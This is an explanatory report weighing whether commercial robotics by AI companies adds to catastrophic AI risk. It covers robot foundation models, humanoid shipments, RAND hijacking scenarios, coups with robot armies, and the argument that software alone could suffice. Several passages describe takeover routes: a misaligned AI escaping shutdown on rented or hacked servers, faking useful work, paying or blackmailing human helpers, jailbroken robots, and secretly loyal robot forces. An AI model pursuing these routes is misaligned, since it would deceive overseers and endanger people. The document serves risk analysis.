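# Does Commercial Robotics by AI Companies Raise the Risk of an AI Catastrophe?

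## What AI companies are building, and what is in dispute

Physical AI, also called embodied AI, senses the physical world and acts on it directly through machines such as robot arms, self-driving cars, four-legged robots and humanoids (robots shaped roughly like people). For decades, the people who built robots and the people who built large AI models worked mostly apart. By late 2026, their work overlaps heavily. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Nvidia develop models that control robots, Tesla is building a humanoid, and many startups and Chinese manufacturers are doing the same.

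Worries about catastrophic AI risk usually concern software. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death, human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over society. Some researchers think commercial robotics raises that risk because it speeds up the development of dangerous AI, intensifies a race among companies and states, and gives AI systems and their users the physical means to do great harm. Others think that software carries nearly all the danger by itself, and that capable robots will follow from general AI no matter who builds them. General AI, or AGI, means AI that can do the intellectual work people can do, at a competitive cost.

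### How a robot foundation model works

Most robots at work today do not use large AI models. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose units that paint cars or assemble circuit boards. An engineer programs the arm's path in advance, the arm repeats it, and a new job requires new programming. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it unless somebody foresaw the problem and added a sensor and a routine to handle it.

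*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer systems as combining the body of a classical robot, which has little autonomy, with the reasoning and planning of a software agent, which has no body. The paper concedes that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, meant to set recent work apart from traditional robotics. The newer systems still have much in common with traditional robots, but their controller is different.

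A robot foundation model is a large model, trained on varied data, that controls robots across many tasks and settings. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge collections of text and pictures to answer questions about images. The vision-language model processes its data as tokens, which are small units of text or image, and predicts which token comes next. It can identify a mug on a cluttered table and has in effect learned that mugs have handles, but it has not learned how to move a robot arm.

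To teach an AI model to control a robot, human operators steer the robot remotely through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images, the written instruction and the motion commands. This remote steering is called teleoperation. The developers then train the model further on these recordings until it responds to an image and an instruction with the movement a human operator would have made.

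A language model outputs text, but a robot arm is controlled by numbers. One solution is to reassign the least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary to movements, which makes them "action tokens". Suppose a command to the arm consists of seven numbers: three for where the hand should move, three for how it should turn, and one for the gripper. If the developers divide the range of each number into 256 steps and assign a token to each step, every command becomes a string of seven tokens, which the model generates the same way it generates a short sentence. Software translates the tokens into motor commands, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

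Producing tokens one at a time is slow, and limiting movements to fixed steps makes them coarse. Many developers therefore attach a separate action module, a smaller network that takes the large model's internal representation of the scene as input and generates a short stretch of smooth motion all at once. The module often starts with random noise and refines it into a usable path.

Long tasks need planning as well as motion, so some developers use two models. Google DeepMind (2025) described a planning model that reasons about the scene, uses digital tools and breaks a mission into steps, and a VLA that carries out those steps. Parada (2026), the company's head of robotics, reported in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the newer planner could manage tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. A smaller VLA in the same family runs on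 the robot itself and adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed body in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, whereas traditional robot programs seldom work on a different body.

Since 2026, general-purpose models that were not built for robots have also been able to do useful work with them. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) showed Google's frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) controlling a simple arm "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task. Argon received pictures from a camera on the arm's wrist, overlaid with a grid of coordinates, and a list of ready-made commands such as grasp, place and move until contact. After each command, it used the next picture to correct its errors. It set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. Engineers had written the commands and calibrated the camera, so Argon chose movements rather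 than controlling the motors.

### Who is building what

Google DeepMind has gone furthest of the leading AI laboratories in supplying models for other firms' robots. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body. DeepMind's partners include the American humanoid maker Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. The company released another model in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, and for now only robotics partners can use it.

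OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It once trained a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube and later shut down its robotics work, but it has returned to the field and plans a humanoid. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that he expected "a cool demo in 2027" and that humanoids would not be common on the streets for several more years. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Altman considers the "brain" harder to make than the body.

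Anthropic makes no robots, but it has run experiments, and in August 2026 it announced a hardware interface called the Model Hardware Standard. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the company's entry into the field. The standard is a common driver, software that lets an AI agent find a device on a network, read its sensors, change its settings and learn its safety limits. Early users have connected microscopes, liquid handlers and robot arms. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude, which learned about the physical world from text and images, still needs expert oversight. For example, when protein samples foamed, researchers at the biotechnology firm Genentech had to guide Claude to recognize a physical failure and not a software bug. The interface works with any company's model, and Anthropic intends to make it open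 source. It could therefore expand the range of equipment that AI agents can operate, even if no more robots are built.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on programming a four-legged robot, using tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them roboticists, had attempted in August 2025. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the team without AI help had taken 361 minutes and the team with an older Claude model 181, while Opus 4.7 working alone took under ten. Opus 4.7 failed the final task, getting the robot to bring back a beach ball, because it could not correct the robot's pushes finely enough as the ball rolled. Neither human team had managed to program this. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general scaling rather than a concerted effort on robotics, which supporters of the software-first view can fairly cite.

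Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company in the field and offers an open model for humanoids called GR00T. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* lists it with Google and OpenAI among the companies developing models and software for robots. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has so far fallen well short of its publicity. Elon Musk once projected 1,000 of them in factories by the end of 2025 and 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 2026. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* says that Tesla missed the first figure and will miss the second, and that human operators were steering the robots in a prominent Optimus demonstration.

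Robotics startups have raised billions of dollars. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI focus on models meant to run on many kinds of robot. Figure and 1X build humanoids and the models that control them, and 1X has been taking orders for a home robot, NEO.

None of these American firms ships nearly as many humanoids as the Chinese makers. Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of world shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The largest, AgiBot, had built 20,000 robots by September 2026. Unitree sells mostly to researchers, teachers, developers and entertainers, while UBTech offers lifelike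 robots for reception desks and a separate line for car and electronics factories.

### How many there are, and how well they work

Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2024. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted roughly 19,100 in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brings its nine-month total above 38,000. AgiBot had 28.8% of third-quarter shipments, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech 19.8%.

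Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments for the whole year range from just over 50,000 to 82,000. The highest looks doubtful because it would require about 44,000 shipments in the last quarter, nearly three times as many as in the quarter before. Shipments are still growing very fast, but from a small base. Nine months of humanoid shipments equal less than 1% of the industrial robots already in use.

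Shipment counts are also a poor measure of how much useful work robots do. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter growth, and AgiBot alone expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. IT之家 reports that humanoids in manufacturing and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth expected in the first half of 2027. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70% of shipments, but a category that broad could include both robots that greet customers and robots that load machines.

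Success rates vary widely with the task and the hand. These are results for Gemini Robotics 2 from July 2026, as Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists them:

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
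| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Pick and place | 74.2% |
| | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

Simple grippers on fixed arms do well, but robotic hands with fingers do badly at tasks that need force and alignment together. Engadget notes that Google had trained the model on every task in its demonstration video. A good score on tasks a model was trained on is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks.

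Four months later, version 2.5 ran an Apollo 2 humanoid on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and set them in trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Across the tasks that Google DeepMind tested, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over earlier versions. If those are relative gains, even a doubling would raise the light-bulb score to only 72%.

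Factories need highly reliable robots. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. Errors also compound over long jobs. A robot with a 96% chance of completing each step would complete twenty steps only about 44% of the time, if the errors were independent and it could not recover from them. Recovering from errors therefore matters as much as avoiding them, and the robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial filled gaps in its trays unprompted. Three years ago, Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, would have said that robots would probably not enter daily life in his lifetime. He now expects them to do so in five to ten years.

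### Three questions and one test

Many of the harms from robots are outside this dispute. Perlo and colleagues list harms such as industrial injuries, spying by household machines, lost jobs and unclear liability, which are serious but rarely catastrophic in the sense defined above. They also accept that many of the risks extend those of AI without a body. The remaining disagreement is about whether robotics speeds up general AI, whether it intensifies racing, and whether it gives AI or its users physical power they would otherwise lack.

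A useful answer to all three questions depends on the counterfactual effect of a company's robotics, which is the difference between what happens if the company builds robots and what would have happened if it had not. Suppose a firm could sell 10,000 of the 100,000 humanoids that customers will buy next year, but stays out of the market for safety's sake. If its rivals pick up 9,000 of the lost orders, the world has 1% fewer new robots rather than 10% fewer. The firm's engineers find other work, perhaps with those rivals and perhaps on the firm's own frontier models. The effect is larger for a firm whose model runs on many makers' robots and has no close substitute, because its absence would slow the whole field until another firm caught up.

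The first question is whether commercial robotics speeds up general AI. Progress in robotics that also makes general AI more capable is called spillover, and it might come through new training data, new methods or new revenue. Much of the visible benefit in 2026 goes from general AI to robotics. VLAs begin as general vision-language models, and Infobae reports that Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of practice simulations and to help find out why robots were failing. This does not rule out spillover, but anyone who claims it has to show that the money, chips and researchers now in robotics advance general AI more than they would in their next-best use, which for an AI company may well be general AI itself.

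Racing means that companies or states take less time and care because they fear a rival will get there first. AI companies were racing before they took up robots, so robotics adds to the problem only if a new market, or China's lead in humanoids, makes someone hurry who would otherwise have taken more care. A company that withdraws from robotics might ease the pressure on its rivals, but it might equally leave the market to the least careful of them.

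Physical power is the most direct of the three. Today, an AI system pursuing a harmful aim outside computers usually needs a person to do the physical work, and that person can refuse, bungle the job or call the police. Capable robots would remove that check. The concern covers both misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and human owners who could use obedient machines in place of soldiers or workers who might refuse. Either could end in a takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, gain power that nobody else can check. Even without one company's robots, an AI system could still pay or deceive people, break into existing machines, or use robots that other companies would have sold anyway. How much that company's robots add to these means depends on how many there are, what they can do unsupervised, and how soon someone else would have built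 them.

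## The case that robots add a danger of their own

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues of RAND, an American policy research organization, warn that millions of robots could one day be a single software update away from serving an enemy armed with AI. Other writers worry less about someone who hijacks robots than about someone who owns them lawfully, such as a president or the head of a company. Put together, their arguments run like this:

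1. Companies will put millions of robots into homes, streets, factories and armies, and these robots will become able to do most kinds of physical work.
2. One person, group, state or misaligned AI system could gain command of a great many of them at once, by breaking in, by controlling their software, or simply by owning them.
3. The robots would carry out orders that human workers and soldiers would refuse.
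4. The need for willing human helpers is one of the main obstacles to mass violence and to illegal seizures of power.
5. People could not quickly switch the robots off, and in time could not manage without them.
6. Therefore, capable robots in large numbers raise the chance of catastrophe above what the same AI could cause through software alone.

No single author defends every step. Some steps need only a great many ordinary machines, while others need AI well beyond today's.

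### Hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues include self-driving cars, drones, and household and business machines as robots, so most of the "millions" they count are not humanoids. They point out that the world's robots far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US federal government, who would have to protect the public from them. The comparison is loose because it sets a world total against one country's staff.

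Their central idea is the "robotics insider threat". In security work, an insider is someone who already has access, such as an employee with keys. A hijacked robot has access too, since its owner has let it into the kitchen, the warehouse or the hospital. An attacker might not need to install malicious code, because a robot that follows ordinary instructions could follow a hostile one and work out the steps by itself. Someone who hijacks an old-fashioned factory arm still has to program every movement, so they gain much less.

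Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by attacker and severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare using all three |
| Organized groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
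| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The table covers only human attackers, but Vermeer and colleagues say a misaligned AGI could also coordinate the largest attacks. They leave out robots that an enemy state itself builds and sends to war.

Their main example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks there. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk from the blasts, fires and chemicals. The attack also damages a significant part of the country's oil refining capacity and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs could be slow because people would no longer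 trust robots, and there might be too few trained humans to replace them.

This would be a disaster, but the United States would survive it. To threaten extinction or a lasting loss of human control, an attacker would have to do the same in many places at once, or use the chaos as one step in a larger seizure of power. The example also has more to do with transport than with humanoids. Vehicles, drones and locomotives could carry out most of the attack, and they would still be available if a company declined to build a humanoid. The attacker also needs a great quantity of explosives, and the example begins after somebody has obtained them.

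Vermeer and colleagues do consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialized ones, because a hacker who takes control of one can use all its abilities. A hacked humanoid can do much more harm than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that versatility brings risks far beyond the collisions and excessive force that robot engineers have traditionally tried to prevent. For example, a robot cleaning a kitchen could mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas, and a maintenance robot could cut off a building's electricity at the wrong time. Sinha and colleagues focus mainly on mistakes, but an attacker could make a robot do the same things on purpose.

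A more versatile robot can do more kinds of harm, but the worst harm it can do is not always greater. A driverless lorry can only drive, but it can kill more people in a minute than a humanoid could. Robots with hands can attempt jobs that vehicles cannot do, such as opening doors, handling chemicals, using equipment made for people and repairing other machines, though they are still unreliable at many of these.

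Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. Their worst cases require a robot that moves freely, handles objects skilfully and carries a computer powerful enough to run AGI. The onboard computer matters because people can stop a robot that depends on a distant data centre by cutting its connection. Vermeer and colleagues suggest governments might need to ban robots with all three features in some sensitive settings.

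### Commanding many robots at once

To hijack robots on a large scale, an attacker needs a weakness that many of them share. Many companies make humanoids, and a flaw in one company's software may not exist in another's, but three Chinese makers account for about three-quarters of recent shipments. If a single model comes to run on many kinds of robot, one attack might work on all of them. Perlo and colleagues report that robots controlled by language models inherit those models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, the use of carefully written prompts to get past a model's safety training.

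A manufacturer can send its robots an update, so it does not need to find a flaw. This is one reason Vermeer and colleagues worry that American dependence on Chinese robots could let China carry out spying and sabotage on a large scale. The same reasoning applies to any government that can pressure a manufacturer, and to any employee with access to the update system.

None of this requires AGI. Human hackers could cause a traffic jam by ordering 10,000 connected cars to brake at the same moment, and the cars would not need advanced AI to obey. Machines need highly capable AI when they have to act together for days, adapt to resistance and do unfamiliar work. The robot insurgency in RAND's table requires very capable AI as well as many robots.

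Hijacked robots might be hard to stop. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a physical AI safety lab called Convergent Robotics, point out that people might have to go to many warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut down a fleet. A manufacturer with a permanent connection to every robot could stop them all remotely, but attackers could also use that connection to get in.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND explored how American officials might respond to an attack by AI agents. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents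 outside anyone's control had carried it out and were taking over factories.

In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. Many said that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible once they had spread so far. These doubts are useful evidence about how prepared the government is, but weak evidence about how much danger robots add. The designers had decided in advance that the attack would succeed. They also combined robots with water and power systems, which hackers can attack without any robots. Running the exercise again without the robots would have helped show what difference they made.

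The participants were unsure who had launched the attack, which suggests a further danger. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States should act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to stop the AI from spreading. An attack that killed a few dozen people could therefore lead to a far deadlier war if officials wrongly blamed China. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, so an attack using hijacked humanoids could make that mistake more likely.

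The danger also depends on whether capable robots or dangerous AI comes first. If millions of capable robots are already at work when a misaligned AI becomes able to attempt a takeover, it could try to hijack them immediately. If few robots exist at that point, the AI or its users would first have to build them, which would give people time to notice and intervene. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AGI could control robots and would set off a rush to build them, but still expects the build-up to take a few years.

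Commercial robotics therefore raises the risk of hijacking mainly by increasing the number of capable, connected robots that exist when dangerous AI arrives. Humanoids have added little so far because there are still few of them.

### Doing without human helpers

Alt and colleagues observe that digital AI acts on the physical world only through people. To poison a water supply, for example, an AI system without a robot might have to persuade one person to buy chemicals and another to release them. A sufficiently capable robot could do both. Alt and colleagues also give the example of an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound by accident, on purpose or on someone's orders. Physical actions are often irreversible, whereas a company can usually restore a deleted file from a backup.

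The more human helpers an AI's plan needs, the more likely one of them is to expose it. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of realizing what is going on and raising the alarm, a plan with ten helpers has about a 40% chance of exposure, and a plan with a hundred has over 99%. The 5% is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern. Small plots can often escape exposure already, especially if the AI divides the work into errands that look innocent. Robots would therefore make the biggest difference to plans that would otherwise need hundreds or thousands of people, such as occupying a city or running a secret weapons factory.

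Robots also have disadvantages as accomplices. An owner may notice that a robot has gone missing, the manufacturer may record its movements, and the robot's own model may refuse a harmful request. A hijacked household robot would also have trouble getting into a secure laboratory.

A robot must complete long and unfamiliar jobs without help to replace a human accomplice. That requires much better AI than today's, but a small plot might need only one or two such robots. Replacing an army of accomplices would also require a very large number of robots.

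Robots could also weaken some safety measures that software alone cannot remove. Engineers can fit a robot with a physical device that limits its force or cuts its power, but Alt and colleagues point out that a robot with skilful hands might be able to alter its own hardware. In the extreme case, robots could also repair and build other robots, which would reduce AI's dependence on human workers.

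### Coups and the need for citizens

Seizing and holding a country takes thousands of helpers, so the argument about human refusal is stronger for coups than for small plots. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discussed the report on AI-enabled coups he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to change what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so they try to join whichever group they think will win. Plotters may capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or gather the generals and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, people start to believe the plotters, and the support becomes real. A tenth of the army can succeed this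 way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers cannot safely find out that they are the majority.

Established democracies rarely have military coups. In the United States, soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so a plotter would struggle to win the first supporters. Even a successful coup can fail later if the rest of society will not cooperate. In Davidson's example, widespread discontent in Ghana led a military regime to return power to a more democratic government.

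Robots could remove both obstacles. Davidson thinks that if an army replaced its soldiers with robots, current law might allow the government to program the robots to obey only the head of state. If robots and other AI systems could also run the economy, a new regime would have less to fear from strikes.

Davidson suggests that a plotter could carry out a coup with only 10% of the robots if those were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The scenario also depends on robots having replaced most human troops. In a mixed army, soldiers could fight the disloyal robots or cut off their power and ammunition.

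The example also depends on how the other 90% behave. If programmers made those robots defend the constitution, the robots could make a coup harder than it is today, because they would not switch sides out of fear. Robots could therefore either strengthen or remove the protection that soldiers now provide, depending on who writes their instructions and who can check them.

Part of Davidson's argument doesn't require robots. A head of state could replace reluctant officials with AI systems, or gain an advantage by denying opponents access to the best AI. Robots matter when a ruler needs physical force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, whereas an automated army and police force could suppress uprisings with complete loyalty.

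It also describes how others might take control of such a force, through hidden access built into the software, instructions planted by insiders, or a cyberattack. A cyberattack on a robot army would be especially attractive to an enemy, who could use it to take over the army as well as to disable it.

A robot army needs many machines and AI good enough to fight, patrol and hold ground, but ordinary household and delivery robots would be enough for surveillance. Perlo and colleagues warn that mobile robots could watch people in places that fixed cameras do not cover, and that officials or company insiders could use the recordings to suppress dissent.

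Governments decide how to arm and program their robot soldiers, so makers of civilian robots contribute less to this danger unless armies adopt their models or the makers keep control of the robots they sell. Elon Musk raised the question of control on a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, while arguing for a larger stake in the company. The Autopian quotes him as saying, "I don't feel comfortable building that robot army unless I have a strong influence." Musk was worried about losing his position at Tesla, and said he wanted influence, not control. Still, the remark shows that a company's leaders may expect to keep a say over its robots after they are built. Tesla is a long way from having such an army, and BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) reports that experts question the plan.

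Binder argues more broadly that governments listen to their citizens partly because they have always needed them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Rulers who get their money from oil can more easily ignore the public, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Automation could also change the balance of power between countries, because a small state with automated industry could produce more weapons than a much more populous state without it. If production doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the output.

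The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than the slogan suggests. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps it accountable. Binder also says the outcome is not inevitable. Courts, elections and a free press may survive if they are strong before automation arrives, but they ultimately depend on armed people respecting them, which is why the loyalty of a robot army matters so much.

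The two political dangers would probably arrive at different times, and the danger of a coup could come years earlier. A ruler could stop depending on soldiers once robots could do the work of the army and police, even if most other jobs still needed people. The ruler could stop depending on taxpayers only once robots and AI could do most of the work in the economy.

Private owners could gain power too. Alt and colleagues expect robots to concentrate wealth because a large fleet requires factories, supply chains and repair services that few companies can afford. Perlo and colleagues add that people could come to depend on robot owners for necessities such as food and shelter. Falling prices might spread ownership, and Binder notes that Unitree already sells a small humanoid for about $13,500. But wider ownership would do little to spread power if a few companies still controlled the models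 that run the robots.

### Gradual dependence on machines

People could also lose influence without a coup or an attack. Alt and colleagues describe how, once machines do most of the work, companies redesign workplaces around them, as has already happened in some warehouses and ports. Workers then lose the practical knowledge needed to do the job, repair the machines or even supervise them. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built around cars, which planners now struggle to change after decades of construction.

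Competition could produce the same result in armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will replace human operators with AI systems because AI is faster and may be cheaper. Operations would then become too complex and opaque for people to oversee properly. The paper suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, since human officers can show compassion or disobey an order.

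People can depend on machines and still control them. Cities already depend on electricity, for example, and people still decide how to run the power grid. People lose control only when they can no longer repair, replace or overrule the machines without losses they would find unacceptable. The early stages of this process need many robots but not very intelligent ones, since simple machines are enough to make a warehouse unsuitable for human workers. The later stages, in which people could no longer run essential industries themselves, would require far more capable AI.

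A slow process also gives people time to respond. A port can train some workers to operate it by hand and pay the extra cost. An army is less free to do this, because keeping people in charge could make it slower than an enemy that does not.

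## The case that software carries most of the danger

People who think software carries most of the danger argue that a misaligned AI could do little with a fleet of hijacked robots unless it could also plan a long campaign, deceive its supervisors and break into well-guarded systems. They say an AI with those abilities would be extremely dangerous even if humanoid robots did not exist. They conclude that the robots companies are now building add little to the chance of the worst outcomes.

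### A large population without bodies

One version of the argument is about whether AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity. It assumes that the AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that it is trying to defeat humanity, without explaining why it would.

This argument depends heavily on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then provide 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years, which is enough to run 317 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including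 reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The inputs loosely follow Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AI progress partly by comparing computers with brains, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the company could run about 32 million, still more than ten times the number of people in the US armed forces. Even if the company had spent its whole budget on training, it could reuse any computers it owned, and investors would probably pay to run an AI that had just proved so valuable. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run on less of it.

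If several hundred million highly skilled people on another planet wanted to conquer Earth and could reach it only through the internet, most governments would consider them a grave threat, even though none of them could pick up a gun here.

Humans can switch off the servers that AI systems run on, so a hostile AI would need a base that was safe from shutdown. It might persuade human allies to rent servers in their own names, or strike a deal with a government for protection. It might also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do useful work while doing something else. From there it could recruit more people, make more money and develop weapons, until attacking the base became as risky as attacking a small, well-armed country.

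Keeping AI scarce would not necessarily prevent this. If companies ran only a few copies but ordinary servers were plentiful, a single escaped copy could rent or hack some servers and multiply with little competition.

The last step of the argument still involves machines, because to overpower armies the AI would need weapons of its own or control of other people's. One suggested method is to set up manufacturing robots that build military equipment. The argument gives good reasons to think an AI could start a takeover without a body, but weaker reasons to think it could finish one without machines. Keeping power stations and chip factories running afterwards would be a further problem.

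### How a computer program can act on the world

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists several ways for an AI to get physical work done. The simplest is to use people. An AI could pay, trick or blackmail them, or just ask, much as some crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. Through the internet, it could also do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do.

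Yudkowsky and Soares give some early examples of AI influencing people. One language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model that had flattered its users, many of them demanded it back. These cases show that AI can draw crowds and win people's loyalty by accident, but people risked very little by going to a parade or complaining to a company. Helping with a serious crime is much riskier, and an AI's plan might need helpers who kept going after they became suspicious.

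A plan that needs only two or three helpers is much less fragile. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Biology supports this case better than any other route because a contagious disease spreads by itself, so a few people could do all the physical work. An army, by contrast, must put a soldier or a machine in every place it wants to hold.

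Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to use robots. They think software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently capable AI could seize these robots, by hacking them or fooling their owners, and get much more out of them. They add that the longer AI takes to become that capable, the more robots there will be for it to use. This supports the worry about commercial robotics, although Yudkowsky and Soares regard robots as only one option among many.

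The software-first case then runs as follows:

1. An AI capable of attempting a takeover could use people, money, networks, laboratories and existing machines without leaving its servers.
2. Those means could be enough to cause the worst outcomes.
3. Therefore, new robots change the total risk little.

The first step is fairly well supported, since people already use computers to hire strangers, trade shares, order laboratory supplies and break into industrial systems. The second is much harder to establish because nobody has tried to conquer the world that way.

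### What AI companies treat as grave

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they consider most dangerous. Each framework sets thresholds, and the company is supposed to add safeguards or stop if it finds that a model has crossed one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has a lower threshold, which includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describe the most severe harms in more general terms.

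| Framework | Capabilities that the company tracks | Place of robotics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No category |
| OpenAI, Governance | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | No category |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | An example of a field where automated research could be dangerous |
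| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; stealth | No category |

None of the four companies, including Google, has a threshold for a model's skill at controlling robots, even though Google DeepMind supplies robot models to several manufacturers. The companies evidently expect the most serious near-term harms to come from a model's knowledge, its ability to hack and to influence people, and the speed at which it can improve AI.

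Anthropic comes closest to an exception, because it lists robotics alongside energy, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its threshold covers AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, so it would apply to a model that could design better robots even if Anthropic never sold a robot. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, partly because that alone could make all the other dangers arrive quickly. Supporters of the software-first view would give much the same reason for focusing on software.

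Physical equipment also matters in biology. A model reaches OpenAI's highest biological level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could, once connected to tools and equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An automated laboratory is a robot in the broad sense, so the company does treat automating physical work as a grave danger in at least one setting. By contrast, it lists nuclear weapons only as a subject for research, partly because fissile material and specialized equipment are so hard to get.

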